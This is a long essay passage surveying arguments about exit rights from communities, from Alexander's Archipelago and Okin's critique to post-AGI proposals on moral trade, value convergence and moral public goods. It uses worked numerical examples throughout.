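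Lesbiantopia does not have to admit Ruth, since communities may restrict immigration, but the capital does. UniGov governs the capital directly, tries to keep it inoffensive and lets in anyone who wants to come, so it always appears first on the list that children learn. If Ruth dislikes the capital too, she can gather enough like-minded people, ask for a ship and found a new community on empty land.

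She still needs protection after she arrives. The ban on war stops Christiantopia from invading her new home to bring her back. UniGov also controls harms that cross borders. If other communities emit so much carbon that they threaten to destroy hers, UniGov orders them to stop and sends the army if they refuse.

The last rule could hurt Ruth. Alexander worries that families will move to a community with excellent schools and high taxes, educate their children there and then leave to avoid paying for anyone else's. UniGov would charge such people higher taxes in their new homes. Alexander first suggests sending the money to the old community, then notices that someone like Ruth might subsidise the people who oppressed her, and proposes that UniGov keep it instead. But an official would still have to decide who left for freedom and who left to save money, and a mistake could mean extra taxes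 for someone who fled oppression.

An example with invented numbers shows how the rules for leaving depend on one another. Suppose that life in Lesbiantopia would be worth 70 to Ruth, but she has heard only frightening stories about the outside and thinks life there would be worth 10. The burdens of leaving total 80, with 20 for the journey, 30 for what the elders threaten to do to her family and 30 for losing her parents and friends.

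| What UniGov provides | Outside option as Ruth sees it | Exit cost | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 80 | −70 |
| Lessons | 70 | 80 | −10 |
| Lessons and free passage | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Lessons, free passage and protection from threats | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| All of these, but only the capital will admit her | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| All of these, but no open capital, and the next best place is worth 25 | 25 | 30 | −5 |

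With the lessons alone, Ruth would know a lot about other places but could not reach them. Even with every rule in force, she loses 30 by leaving her parents and friends, and UniGov cannot prevent that loss.

### How limited is UniGov?

UniGov has few responsibilities, but its powers within them are very large. Alexander writes that it "does very very little" and that, apart from its work with children and taxes, it is the perfect night-watchman state. This is fair as a description of how few responsibilities it has, since Christiantopia can still run its own economy and set its own rules on sex, dress and worship.

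The common authority Alexander describes seems closer to a federal government than to a night-watchman state. Every community pays for its army, which can defeat any of them. To control carbon, it would have to measure emissions everywhere and decide who must cut how much. It teaches a class to every child, so its officials decide what counts as brainwashing, and devout parents may fear that they will include their religion. Later in the essay, while discussing racial segregation in the American South, Alexander adds redistributive taxes from richer communities to poorer ones and a strong central government that ruthlessly prevents communities from hurting each other.

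UniGov could not easily be much weaker, though, because Ruth needs nearly all of these powers. To guarantee effective exit, an authority must be stronger than the community most determined to keep its members and must operate inside that community, where the children and the embassy are.

The threat to burn Christiantopia is presumably a joke, but it illustrates a real difficulty in enforcing exit rights. Destroying the city would kill or ruin other people like Ruth who had not yet left. UniGov would be unlikely to do that over one father locking a door, and fathers would know it. The threat might deter a government from closing its border to everyone, but it would do little to stop pressure within a family. Fines and arrests would be more credible, but they would involve the authority much more closely in daily life, since they would require police who could enter homes and courts that could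 decide whether a mother's pleading amounted to coercion.

Alexander avoids some of this by imagining that everyone in the archipelago is intensely patriotic about it, so the Christians do not regard UniGov as an atheist organisation that is trying to steal their children. Parents would find it hard to feel such loyalty if they believed that their daughter was damned and that UniGov had paid for her to leave. The archipelago was supposed to work without agreement on values, yet it relies on strong loyalty to the institution that takes people away.

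### Kukathas's case against the framework

Kukathas (2012), in *E pluribus plurum, or, how to fail to get to utopia*, rejects Nozick's claim that the framework is equivalent to the minimal state. He thinks that the kind of utopia Nozick wants is possible only without a state. Mark Friedman sets out his reasons, and disputes them, in Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*

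One reason is that even a minimal state needs money, and taxes could destroy communities that produce little surplus. A tax of 5 per person would have little effect on a trading town with a surplus of 50 per person, but it would ruin a monastery with a surplus of 3.

Kukathas also argues that a state that protects exit has to decide how easy to make it. UniGov, for example, provides a free ticket, but it could also provide a month's lodging or a year of language lessons, and a right to leave does not determine how much it should provide. Nozick's own minimal state could not tax other people to buy Ruth's ticket. Nozick later called his early libertarianism "seriously inadequate", partly because it left room for humane considerations but did not integrate them closely enough into the theory. But in 2001 he still believed that a society should use coercion only to enforce an "ethics of respect",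 which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* describes as a set of negative rights (rights against interference).

Kukathas's deepest objection is that a state will always be more than a framework. It will offer its own way of life and have the force to tax and reorganise society in its own interests.

Friedman replies that Kukathas has misunderstood what Nozick was trying to prove. Nozick imagines people in a stateless society who mostly respect one another's rights. They hire agencies to protect them, one agency becomes dominant because protection is a natural monopoly, and it eventually turns into a minimal state without violating anyone's rights. Friedman argues that if people would freely choose their way out of anarchy, nobody could force them back into it without violating their rights. He adds that the poor record of actual states does not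 refute an argument about an ideal one, and that where anarchy exists today it is violent and chaotic.

This is a reasonable defence of Nozick's theory, but it is little help to a person who needs to leave, because that person depends on what a real authority would do. Friedman says Nozick did not address that question.

Bader's analysis also undermines the equivalence, without relying on a preference for anarchy. He argues that the case from utopia limits how large the state may be but not how small, so it leaves open whether a smaller state, or none, would be better. If people stay because moving is expensive or they are misinformed, a larger state might bring them closer to utopia by making it easier to move. The amount of authority needed for exit therefore depends on what keeps people from leaving. Kukathas is right that no guarantor would be neutral, but leaving would not necessarily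 be easier without one, since nobody would then have the job of breaking a pact to return runaways.

### A model or a plan?

A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, asks who would serve in UniGov's army, who would control it and who would write the curriculum. Alexander does not say. The post calls the arrangement taxation without representation, because the islanders pay for a government in which they have no say.

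This is the most serious of the post's objections. In Hirschman's terms, Ruth can exit Christiantopia, but she has neither exit nor voice against UniGov, which governs every island she could move to. Elections would give people a voice but could also weaken the guarantee. If 60 of the 100 islands were strictly religious, their voters might abolish the compulsory lessons and close the embassies. Any check on the guarantor must therefore leave it free to act against popular or numerous communities.

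The post also predicts that communities would keep splitting until each island held one or two people, because anyone who faced a punishment or lost an argument could sail away and start again. This seems exaggerated, because the wizard gives ships only to groups that can sustain a colony. The post argues more persuasively that people would stay in oppressive communities that produced things they needed. A woman with diabetes cannot easily help settle a new island if only the old one makes insulin.

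The post's broadest objection is that we can't draw lessons for our world from one with a wizard in it. The post compares the archipelago to a world where dogs are seven feet tall. Compulsory dog training might make sense there, but that would be no reason to require it here. Commenters reply that every model leaves things out, and that this one helps people judge whether a change brings society closer to an archipelago or further from one. One commenter says the secession of Texas or California would bring it closer.

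Alexander uses the model in much the same way, as a pure case for comparison, and doubts that it is a practical solution. His example is a conservative Christian law school in Canada that forbade students to have sex before marriage. By his account, the province wanted to deny it accreditation as homophobic, because the school would probably frown on gay marriages too, which would leave gay students unable to have sex at all. Alexander would let it open, since anyone who dislikes the rules can attend one of Canada's dozens of other law schools. The comparison works for a law school because its students are adults who apply to join, have other schools to choose from and can leave without losing their families. Ruth had none of these advantages, so in her case the model depends much more on what the wizard supplies.

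### Empty land and willing hosts

Alexander concedes that the real world lacks the archipelago's vast frontier of unsettled land. In the archipelago, people who find no existing community suitable can settle this land as a last resort. A mistreated group can also leave together and start its own community there. This gives its members a better alternative to staying and makes leaving less of a loss, because they keep their friends and perhaps their whole congregation. On Earth, states claim nearly all the habitable land, so founders usually need an existing government's permission.

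He would instead encourage subcultures, especially online, where people can choose whom they associate with and the norms they live by. These groups are easy to leave mainly because they control so little. A person can leave an unpleasant forum in a minute, but joining a better one does not free them from a violent family or a hostile police force.

Without empty land, exit depends on finding a community that accepts newcomers, and Nozick's framework does not oblige any community to do so. This hardly matters in his imaginary worlds, where a person rejected by one association can imagine another. In the archipelago, people who are old, ill or very poor may find that only the capital will take them. If that were true of one person in ten, the capital would have to house and support a tenth of the population with taxes from the communities that had refused them, and UniGov would govern all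 of these people directly. If the capital ran out of room and began to select applicants, anyone rejected everywhere would have a formal right to exit but nowhere to go.

Alexander also doubts that many people would use the right to exit. Americans can get a passport fairly cheaply and can move between fifty states with different laws and taxes, yet he sees few of them moving for political reasons. They have homes, jobs, friends and relatives where they are. He thinks only refugees with nothing to lose and the very rich can really leave a country behind.

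This fits badly with his hope that the right to leave would restrain oppressors as well as rescue their victims. He imagines factory owners who lose all their workers to a communally owned factory down the road and decide they had better allow a union. But if most of the workers stay because they have families and houses nearby, the owners have little reason to allow one.

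## The view that members also need rights inside their communities

The political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the people a group treats worst are often the least able to leave it, largely because the customs that harm them also prepare them poorly for life elsewhere. The factory workers who stay because their families live nearby face a much milder form of this problem.

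Okin wanted to keep exit rights. *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* (Ben-Porath, 2010) quotes her as saying that for a consistent liberal the right to leave one's group of origin "trumps any group right". But a woman may be unable to use that right, or may not want to because she values her religion and her relatives and objects only to how they treat her. Okin therefore also wanted women to have fair treatment and a real say inside their groups.

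### Who can use the right to leave

Much of Okin's evidence concerns what happens to girls before they are old enough to leave. In many of the groups she considered, parents give daughters less schooling than sons, marry them off early and sometimes against their will, and bring them up to defer to men. By the time such a woman can legally leave, she may have a husband, small children and no way to earn a living, so her brother has a much better chance of using the same legal right.

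The group controls most of what makes it hard for a woman to leave. A community that teaches its daughters little has less reason to fear that they will go, so its leaders can mistreat them later with less risk. Okin had already applied Hirschman's ideas to marriage in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), where she argued that the spouse who would lose less by a divorce has more say during the marriage.

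Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, takes an example from Sawitri Saharso's research on abused wives in the Hindustani community of the Netherlands. Dutch law lets these women divorce on the same terms as anyone else. But according to Saharso, they grow up believing that a wife owes her husband unconditional obedience and that marriage makes a girl a mature woman. Saharso adds that their religion forbids divorce and remarriage. A wife who returns to her parents brings disgrace on them, so returning is usually not an option either.

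These women want to leave a husband but would lose a whole community by doing so. People belong to several associations at once, and leaving one can mean expulsion from the others. Theorists of exit tend to overlook this because they consider one association at a time.

Fagan thinks the deepest obstacle to leaving is that it would change a woman's sense of who she is. An outsider could in principle lift a ban on leaving or prevent a threatened punishment, but could do little about this obstacle. Fagan quotes a Hindu woman who describes her culture as "like blood coursing through every vein in my body". She endured ten years of physical abuse before she killed her husband.

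Fagan accepts that she could reflect on her upbringing, and that many people leave such communities and do well. One study and one testimony don't show how many women are in her position, but they are enough to refute the assumption that everyone with a legal right to leave is similarly able to use it.

### What a person needs in order to leave

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out William Galston's four conditions for a meaningful exit, which offer one way to define the ability to leave more precisely. Knowledge means being aware that alternatives exist, and capacity means being able to assess them. Psychological independence means that the person has not been brainwashed and is free to act on their assessment. Fitness means being able to join another way of life and take part in it.

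Hannah, an invented example, is 27 and belongs to a closed religious community. She left school at 14, married at 18, and works in a shop that her husband's uncle owns. She has lost her faith and wants to leave the community.

Hannah sees people from the nearby town every day, so she knows that they live differently. She finds it hard to judge whether she could live as they do, because nearly everything she has heard about them came from the elders. She no longer believes that disobedience is a sin, but she still freezes when her husband raises his voice. She has never rented a room, opened a bank account or applied for a job. She therefore has the knowledge that Galston requires, some of the capacity and independence, and very little of the fitness.

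In terms of the earlier model, knowledge and capacity make Hannah's estimate of U_out more accurate, while fitness raises U_out itself. The model omits psychological independence, because people in it are assumed to leave if they would be better off elsewhere.

Galston's conditions cover little of what Hannah would lose. The political philosopher Brian Barry's *Culture and Equality* (2001) is more useful here, dividing the costs of leaving into three kinds. Intrinsic costs are the loss of things that only membership can provide, such as taking part in a church's sacraments. Associative costs arise when former companions use their ordinary freedom to avoid the person who left. External costs come from penalties that the group has no right to impose, such as getting someone fired for abandoning the faith.

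| What Hannah would lose | Barry's category | What a public authority could do |
|---|---|---|
| Worship as a full member | Intrinsic | Nothing |
| The company of her parents and friends | Associative | Put her in touch with others who have left |
| Her job in the uncle's shop | External | Forbid the dismissal or award compensation |
| Savings that her husband controls | External | Order a fair division |
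| Her safety, if relatives threaten her | External | Issue a restraining order and fund a shelter |

Suppose her best life outside would be worth 50, but leaving would mean losing 10 in intrinsic costs, 30 in associative costs and 40 in external costs. Her floor is then minus 30. An authority that eliminated every external cost would raise it to 10. If the authority also taught her a trade and helped her find somewhere to live, her best life outside might be worth 65, which would raise her floor to 25.

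Hannah would still lose 40 by leaving, and a government could not reduce that loss much further without ordering her family to see her. Ben-Porath cites the political theorist Jacob Levy's remark that a group people could leave without losing anything would not count as a culture. That seems right, since Hannah's life with the people she would miss was worth something.

### Improving the world outside

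Ben-Porath wants governments to focus mainly on what awaits people who leave. She cites the "lost boys" of the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous American sect. Some left by choice, while the leader, Warren Jeffs, sent others away because polygamy works only if young women outnumber young men. Many of them struggled with unemployment and substance abuse. Ben-Porath suggests that boys who saw this may have become less willing to leave, so a right to exit without support afterwards can discourage people from leaving.

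She proposes what she calls entrance paths, which resemble the services countries provide for immigrants. Community colleges would seek out people who had left closed groups. Organisations of former members would get tax exemptions, and people who leave would get help with housing, banks and medical care. For example, after the Supreme Court exempted Amish children from the last two years of compulsory schooling in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the state could have set up a fund for adults who later needed the education they had missed.

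Political theorists disagree about who should pay. Jeff Spinner-Halev would have the Hutterites set aside a few thousand dollars for each person who leaves a colony. Ben-Porath would charge the public instead, because the colony already suffers by losing a member, while the wider society gains one and is the party that values free movement. Her argument works well for language lessons and job training. It is weaker when the person leaving has done years of unpaid work for the group, because the group owes them something for that work regardless of anyone's views on free movement.

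A great advantage of entrance paths is that nobody has to go into a community and change it. But they mainly help people who have already decided to leave. Ben-Porath accepts that the state must also step in when a group violates basic rights, as with a 17-year-old in the sect who has a baby by a relative twice her age, but she thinks ordinary criminal law covers such cases.

### The right to stay and be heard

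Suppose Hannah's husband beats her and the elders tell her to put up with it. Even with a generous grant and a flat in town, she would lose her home and her friends if she left, while he kept his. The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar, whom Ben-Porath quotes, objects that the exit solution puts the heaviest burden on the most vulnerable "while the abusers remain undisturbed". Fagan adds that the exit solution leaves the victim to identify the problem and act on it, so outsiders may take silence as a sign that all is well.

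Okin's alternative was to give women a significant voice in how their families and cultures work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of devout Catholic women who care deeply about their Church, have no significant part in running it, and do not want another. James Dale, whom the Boy Scouts of America expelled for being gay, wanted to stay in the Scouts rather than join another youth organisation. The men in *Hofer v. Hofer* also wanted to stay in their community.

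A right to stay is much harder to enforce than a right to leave. If Hannah announced that she no longer believed in God, a court could protect her membership only by making believers worship with her. If she demanded a vote on who preaches, the court would have to decide how the congregation should govern itself. According to the encyclopedia, supporting people's right to remain invites the state to dictate the membership and internal rules of associations.

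A narrower right seems easier to defend. A court could stop Hannah from losing her home or wages for disagreeing with the elders or complaining about violence, and still leave the choice of preacher to the congregation. Religious groups already obey a good deal of outside law. A reply to Okin in Boston Review calls it puzzling that religious institutions should be exempt from laws against sex discrimination when almost nobody would exempt them from most other civil and criminal law. The reply also calls women's right to leave a religious order crucial but insufficient, because of what such institutions teach girls.

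The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, reads Okin as saying that minorities should generally have no group rights until they have reformed themselves, and he calls that position "impractical, dangerous, and counterproductive". He thinks outsiders often misread minority practices. For example, some Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands chose to wear headscarves at school, partly to reassure conservative parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. The headscarf was one way these girls were already using their voice, and a reformer who banned it would have taken that away.

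Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that theorists see only two options, exit and intervention, because they overlook how the state itself helps make minority women vulnerable. Neither option suits many of these women. One example would be an immigration rule that lets a wife stay in the country only while she remains married. Changing that rule would give her more power at home without any official telling her family how to live.

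### Living at someone else's mercy

The discussion so far has been about bad treatment, but philosophers in the republican tradition in political philosophy think something can be wrong even when the treatment is good. Philip Pettit, the best-known living republican, says that one person dominates another when they can interfere in the other's choices "with impunity and at will". Hannah's husband may be gentle, but if he could hit her or take her wages and nobody would stop him, she has to keep him in a good mood, and both of them know it.

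On this view the floor matters even if a member's treatment never falls that low. If Hannah's present life is worth 70 and her floor is 10, she depends on her husband's goodwill for the other 60.

Pettit does not count interference as domination when it follows the stated wishes of the person interfered with. Suppose a man who drinks too much gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard, with instructions to return it only after a day's notice. The friend does not dominate him by refusing to hand it over sooner. Republican theorists have mostly concluded that people need a voice, so that those with power know their wishes and have to respect them.

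In *Exit Left*, Robert Taylor (2017) replies that exit can often provide the same protection. If the drinker could choose among many keepers of keys and dismiss any who served him badly, he would hardly need to explain himself. Taylor finds a similar idea in Adam Smith, who observed that a tradesman with a thousand customers does not depend absolutely on any one of them. A wife who can afford to leave can also speak more freely if she stays. In *Commercial Republicanism*, Taylor (2024) restates the wider claim that a well-designed commercial society can minimise domination by both governments and fellow citizens.

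Taylor says exit restrains an abuser only if the law permits it, the victim can afford it, and the abuser loses something by it. He also thinks making exit slightly easier can hurt the people who most need protection. Suppose life elsewhere is worth 60, moving costs well-off members 30 and poor members 55, and complaints by the well-off keep everyone's treatment at 35. Nobody leaves. A new railway then cuts everyone's costs by 10. The well-off can now get 40 by moving, so they leave. Without their complaints, the elders can cut the treatment of the poor to 15, which is all the poor could get by leaving. If a relocation grant cut poor members' costs by another 30, they could get 45 by leaving, and the elders would have to treat them at least that well to keep them.

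Taylor therefore wants to strengthen exit by funding shelters, job training, travel vouchers and a basic income. He opposes most attempts to strengthen voice directly. He argues that officials enforcing equality within marriage would need wide discretion over couples' private lives and would abuse it, replacing one kind of domination with another.

That is persuasive about marriage, and Taylor's remedies would do a lot to protect Hannah from her husband, but less to protect her from her congregation. Someone who leaves a bad employer hopes to find a better one, but Hannah can't find other parents. Even with everything in the table and a better life outside, she would tolerate treatment 40 points below her best alternative before leaving, which would give the elders that much power over her. If they were glad to lose a doubter, her threat to leave would not restrain them at all.

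### Kukathas's answer

Kukathas holds that Hannah is free to leave however much she would lose by leaving, and that her upbringing does not change this. In a passage that Fagan quotes, he writes that "a person's preferences have no bearing on whether or not he is free". On his view, freedom depends on whether people may act on their preferences, however they acquired them. A daughter whose upbringing has left her unwilling to disobey is therefore as free to leave as her restless brother.

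His chapter *Exit, freedom and gender* opens with an 1899 letter from Raden Adjeng Kartini, a Javanese noblewoman. She writes that she could shake off the old traditions if a stronger bond did not hold her, "the love I have for those who gave me life". The letter suits his position because a theorist who treated everything that kept Kartini at home as oppression would have to include her love for her parents, which nobody would want to free her from.

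Barry's categories already allow for this, though, because they include losses that no government should try to prevent, such as the loss of a parent's company. Love also does not explain the inequality that troubled Okin. Sons presumably love their parents as much as daughters do, but in the groups she described, sons get more schooling and marry later.

### Groups and states as threats to freedom

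Kukathas's distrust of whoever would correct that inequality is a stronger argument. Jacob Levy, in *Rationalism, Pluralism, and the History of Liberal Ideas*, thinks that liberals on the two sides of this dispute disagree about where the greater danger lies, even if they agree on basic morality. Those he calls rationalists fear local tyranny in families, churches and provinces, and rely on a central state to check it. Pluralists fear the state, and value these groups as places where people live as they choose and as a defence against the state.

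Levy uses history to show why the pluralists deserve a hearing. In sixteenth-century France, Calvinist writers gave the duty of resisting a tyrannical king to magistrates, nobles and cities, because the people as a whole had no organisation through which to act. A state that weakened every such body to free its members would also weaken its own opponents. But Levy grants that some who defended such bodies' ancient liberties were really defending the power of feudal lords over everyone beneath them.

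*Thinking About Groups* (Holbo 2017), a discussion of Levy's book, describes a town where every white family refuses to hire, sell to or mix with one black family, and shuns any white person who breaks ranks. Each white family uses only its ordinary freedom to choose its company, but together they make the black family's life unbearable. In Barry's terms these look like associative costs, which a government should leave alone, yet few people would want it to do nothing about that town. Holbo's rough solution is to hold a group more closely to liberal standards the more power it has. If Hannah's congregation is one of forty in a city, she loses some friends when it shuns her, but if its members own every shop and farm in the valley, she loses her livelihood.

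Holbo also sees a danger in requiring every group to follow the same principles as a liberal state. There would then be no nunneries or girls' schools. People could still leave any community they disliked, but they would have fewer kinds of community to choose from.

### What each added condition requires

A ban on force alone requires very little agreement about how to live, since a sect can promise not to lock anyone in without changing its beliefs. Requiring it to tell members that other communities exist takes slightly more agreement. Ensuring that members can judge those communities requires someone to decide what good judgment is, and guaranteeing their psychological independence requires someone to decide what counts as brainwashing, a problem UniGov also faces. A sect that must give wives an equal say in running it has to accept much of the liberal morality its founders wanted to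 escape.

Each of these steps would help somebody like Hannah, but Ben-Porath points out that they may also harm members whose well-being depends on the community staying as it is. Ben-Porath's own compromise requires much less of the sect, because most of the help is outside it. But a woman who believes that she owes her husband obedience will probably never go to the college or ring the shelter. To reach her sooner, somebody would have to teach her that she may disobey him, an idea her community rejects.

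## Alternatives for a world with advanced AI: better values, moral trade and liberal democracy

Teaching people to disobey their community makes sense only to someone who is confident that the community is wrong. One argument for exit rights after AGI is that nobody should be that confident about values in general. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, which compares several kinds of future that people hope for, makes this argument and favors a world where communities pursue different ideas of a good life.

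### Why nobody should choose values for everyone

If a superintelligent AI or a council of unusually wise people announced that they had found the correct values, other people would have no reliable way to check. People can test an engineer's claim about a bridge by driving lorries over it, but no comparable test would show whether a short ecstatic life is better than a long calm one. Their confidence would be weak evidence, since people have often been sure of moral beliefs that later generations found monstrous.

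A mistake could also be impossible to undo. When one country adopts a bad policy, its citizens can see how their neighbours live and change the policy. If a single power spread the wrong values everywhere, perhaps nobody who disagreed could correct it. Delay also does harm, but less than such a mistake would.

The case for waiting before acting on a proposed set of values depends on people learning enough in the meantime to make up for the delay. Suppose, for illustration, that the values have a 70 percent chance of being right, and that acting on them now is worth 100 if they are right and nothing if they are wrong. Acting now is then worth 70 on average. If taking time for further thought reduced that 100 to 90 but raised the chance of being right to 90 percent, waiting would be worth 81. If it raised the chance only to 75 percent, waiting would be worth 67.5, and acting now would be better.

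Society can learn from communities that live differently. According to *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen argue in a draft paper that society benefits when some people develop unusual moral visions. Most of these visions will be mistaken, but a few may be real advances.

The survey concedes that a permanent rule against imposing values would itself be a kind of lock-in, but argues that if people have to entrench something, they should entrench the framework that leaves the most options open. That is reasonable, but it supports a rule against conquest more directly than it supports exit rights, because a hundred tyrannies that let no one leave would also preserve a variety of values.

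An older proposal, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition, would use AI to find better values. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and would act only where those wishes strongly agreed. Yudkowsky added safeguards, including a "Last Judge" who could veto the result. But the programmers would have to choose the starting point, and the judge would have to find a way to check the answer. If the process worked, it might still recommend a world of many communities.

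### How a free and prosperous world could fall short

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also think it would be a mistake to commit to one vision now, but they doubt that freedom and wealth alone will produce a very good future. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" in *No Easy Eutopia*, published in 2025 by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In this utopia, a hundred billion happy people live on Earth or beyond it and can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, and very few animals suffer.

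MacAskill and Moorhouse think even this world could contain a moral catastrophe, by which they mean the loss of much of the value people could have achieved. History gives some reason to believe them. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with grave wrongs such as slavery or the subjugation of women, and often even the victims did not see these practices as wrong.

A future catastrophe might be equally hard to notice. People might own digital minds and treat them like any other software. They might fill the world with beings who feel constant bliss but have no friendships or knowledge, or reject such beings even though bliss was what mattered. They might ban the most valuable activities as unnatural. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that every available choice looks disastrous on some reasonable moral view, but they don't claim to know which choices would be wrong.

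They also offer a simple model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, each scored between 0 and 1. The factors might include freedom, happiness, diversity and the treatment of digital minds. A world that scores 0.9 on each of five factors is worth about 0.59. If one score falls to 0.1 and the others stay the same, the total drops to about 0.07. If the five scores are independent and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average value is about 0.03.

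*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that this model has no room for futures of negative value, so a world of torture can never be worse than an empty one. This matters a great deal for a minimum standard of treatment, because the model cannot represent most of the futures that exit rights are supposed to prevent.

Common-sense utopia might also fall short because it is too small. On some moral views, value is linear in resources, so twice as many galaxies full of flourishing people are twice as good. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that people could affect at most 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way and left the rest empty would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

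A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against taking such a small number to mean a barren or hollow future, because even our own world without its harm and pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could. Someone who lived happily in the Milky Way would have no reason to flee it.

Exit rights offer little help with this kind of shortfall. People leave a society when they dislike their lives there, but they would be perfectly content despite many of the flaws that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, such as having too few people or enjoying the wrong kind of happiness.

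### Why agreement may not come

The narrow target would be less worrying if everyone eventually reached the correct moral view and acted on it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, argues that this is unlikely even with superintelligent advisers.

People widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may end once everybody has plenty of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. People who start together and each walk ten metres in whatever direction they choose will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart.

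Some present moral agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after years of pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. If exit rights and abundance made communities more independent, this pressure would weaken and moral views might diverge further.

AI advisers cleverer than any human would correct many factual mistakes but wouldn't necessarily change what people want. Politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve aims they already have, and people may use AI in the same way.

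MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreement is unlikely whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the correct view may seem so alien that people refuse to act on it, or avoid learning it. If there are not, people who begin with different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to arrive at the same views.

Greater wealth might make people more generous, since a billionaire with ten houses gets little from another, but the evidence so far is discouraging. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires together hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income.

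### Dividing the galaxies

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about a world where only some people hold the correct moral view and bargain with everyone else. In a moral trade, people exchange things because they disagree about what matters. For example, if Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob might agree to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both would think the world had improved.

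In their larger example, most people want a common-sense utopia, which needs only the Milky Way. A minority are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing in the universe as possible and would fill every galaxy with it. The two groups agree that the majority will get the Milky Way and the minority will get all the other galaxies.

Suppose the majority begins with 99 percent of every galaxy and the minority with 1 percent. The majority cares only about the Milky Way, so it trades its share of all the other galaxies for the minority's share of the Milky Way. The majority goes from 99 percent of what it wants to all of it, and the minority goes from 1 percent of what it wants to everything except one galaxy in 20 billion. The trade doesn't require either group to persuade the other of its values.

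Moral trade works best when the parties want different things. If Annie and Bob both care most about worship but serve different gods, no temple will satisfy both, and each will want all the land. Claudia, who cares about forests, could make a better trade with either of them. Groups whose values are linear in resources may resemble Annie and Bob, since each would always want another galaxy.

The parties also need something to trade. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* warns that AI could concentrate power through coups or by shifting wealth from workers to the owners of capital. Those who shape the future would then represent fewer value systems. If everyone who cared about digital minds were poor and powerless, the owners of those minds would have little reason to bargain with them.

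An exit right helps dissenters survive as a group, because they can leave a community that would silence them and live by their own beliefs elsewhere. It does not give them resources, whether on Earth or in space. The men who lost in *Hofer v. Hofer* could keep their new faith after leaving the colony, but they had no share of its assets to bargain with.

### The danger of threats

The conditions that allow moral trade also allow extortion. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice does not. Alice could then threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her resources for purposes he thinks worthless.

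Suppose carrying out the threat would cost Alice 1, while Bob would give up 50 to prevent it. She demands 40. If Bob pays, he loses 40 and gains nothing he didn't have before the threat. If he refuses and she goes ahead, the animals suffer. Either way, he is worse off than if Alice had never existed, whereas an ordinary trade leaves both parties better off.

Carrying out a few threats could destroy much of the value of the future. If 99 percent of all resources did good and the other 1 percent did 100 times as much harm per unit of resources, the harm would slightly outweigh the good. People with the best values may also be the least willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people with worse values.

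A law against extortion is an obvious remedy, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure every group would accept one or that it would last. They say they have not studied threats closely, and that researchers publish little about them because public discussion could make threats more likely.

Exit rights would remove some threats but not the one against Bob. If Alice threatened to torture her own subjects but they could leave safely, she would have no hostages. The animals in the example can't leave, however, and Bob would still care about them if he moved to the other side of the galaxy, so his own freedom to leave doesn't protect him.

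### What separate communities may fail to pay for

Moral trade between two parties can at best give each of them everything it wants from both their shares. A larger gain is possible when thousands of groups have different main interests but all care a little about the same thing. In economics, a public good is something that benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Tom Davidson, MacAskill and Mia Taylor, applies the idea to outcomes people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming or to poverty in distant countries.

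In a hypothetical archipelago, 100 communities have 10 units of wealth each. A unit spent at home is worth 1 to the community that spends it and nothing to the others. A unit spent on protecting animals everywhere is worth 0.05 to each of the 100 communities, or 5 in total.

| What the communities do | Value to each one that spends at home | Value to each one that contributes |
|---|---|---|
| All spend at home | 10 | – |
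| One contributes | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| All but one contribute | 59.5 | 49.5 |
| All contribute | – | 50 |

Every community would be five times better off if all of them contributed than if none did. But each does better by spending at home, whatever the others choose, so the animals get nothing without an enforceable agreement. This problem remains even if all 100 communities treat their own members very well and everyone is completely free to move between them.

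Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor give a more extreme version. A million people each own a galaxy and value their own private projects a thousand times as much as a good they all share. If everyone switches to the shared good, each gets a million times as much of it as one galaxy would produce, so each ends up a thousand times better off than if everyone had pursued private projects.

The paper concludes that power should be widely spread, because having more contributors makes the bargain more attractive. In the archipelago above, if 10 communities held the same 1,000 units between them, each would get 100 by spending at home and only 50 from the shared good, so they would not want the agreement. But power should not be so fragmented that nobody can make people contribute. The paper warns against a world with millions of independent polities and no way to compel payment, which is close to what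 Kukathas and Yarvin want.

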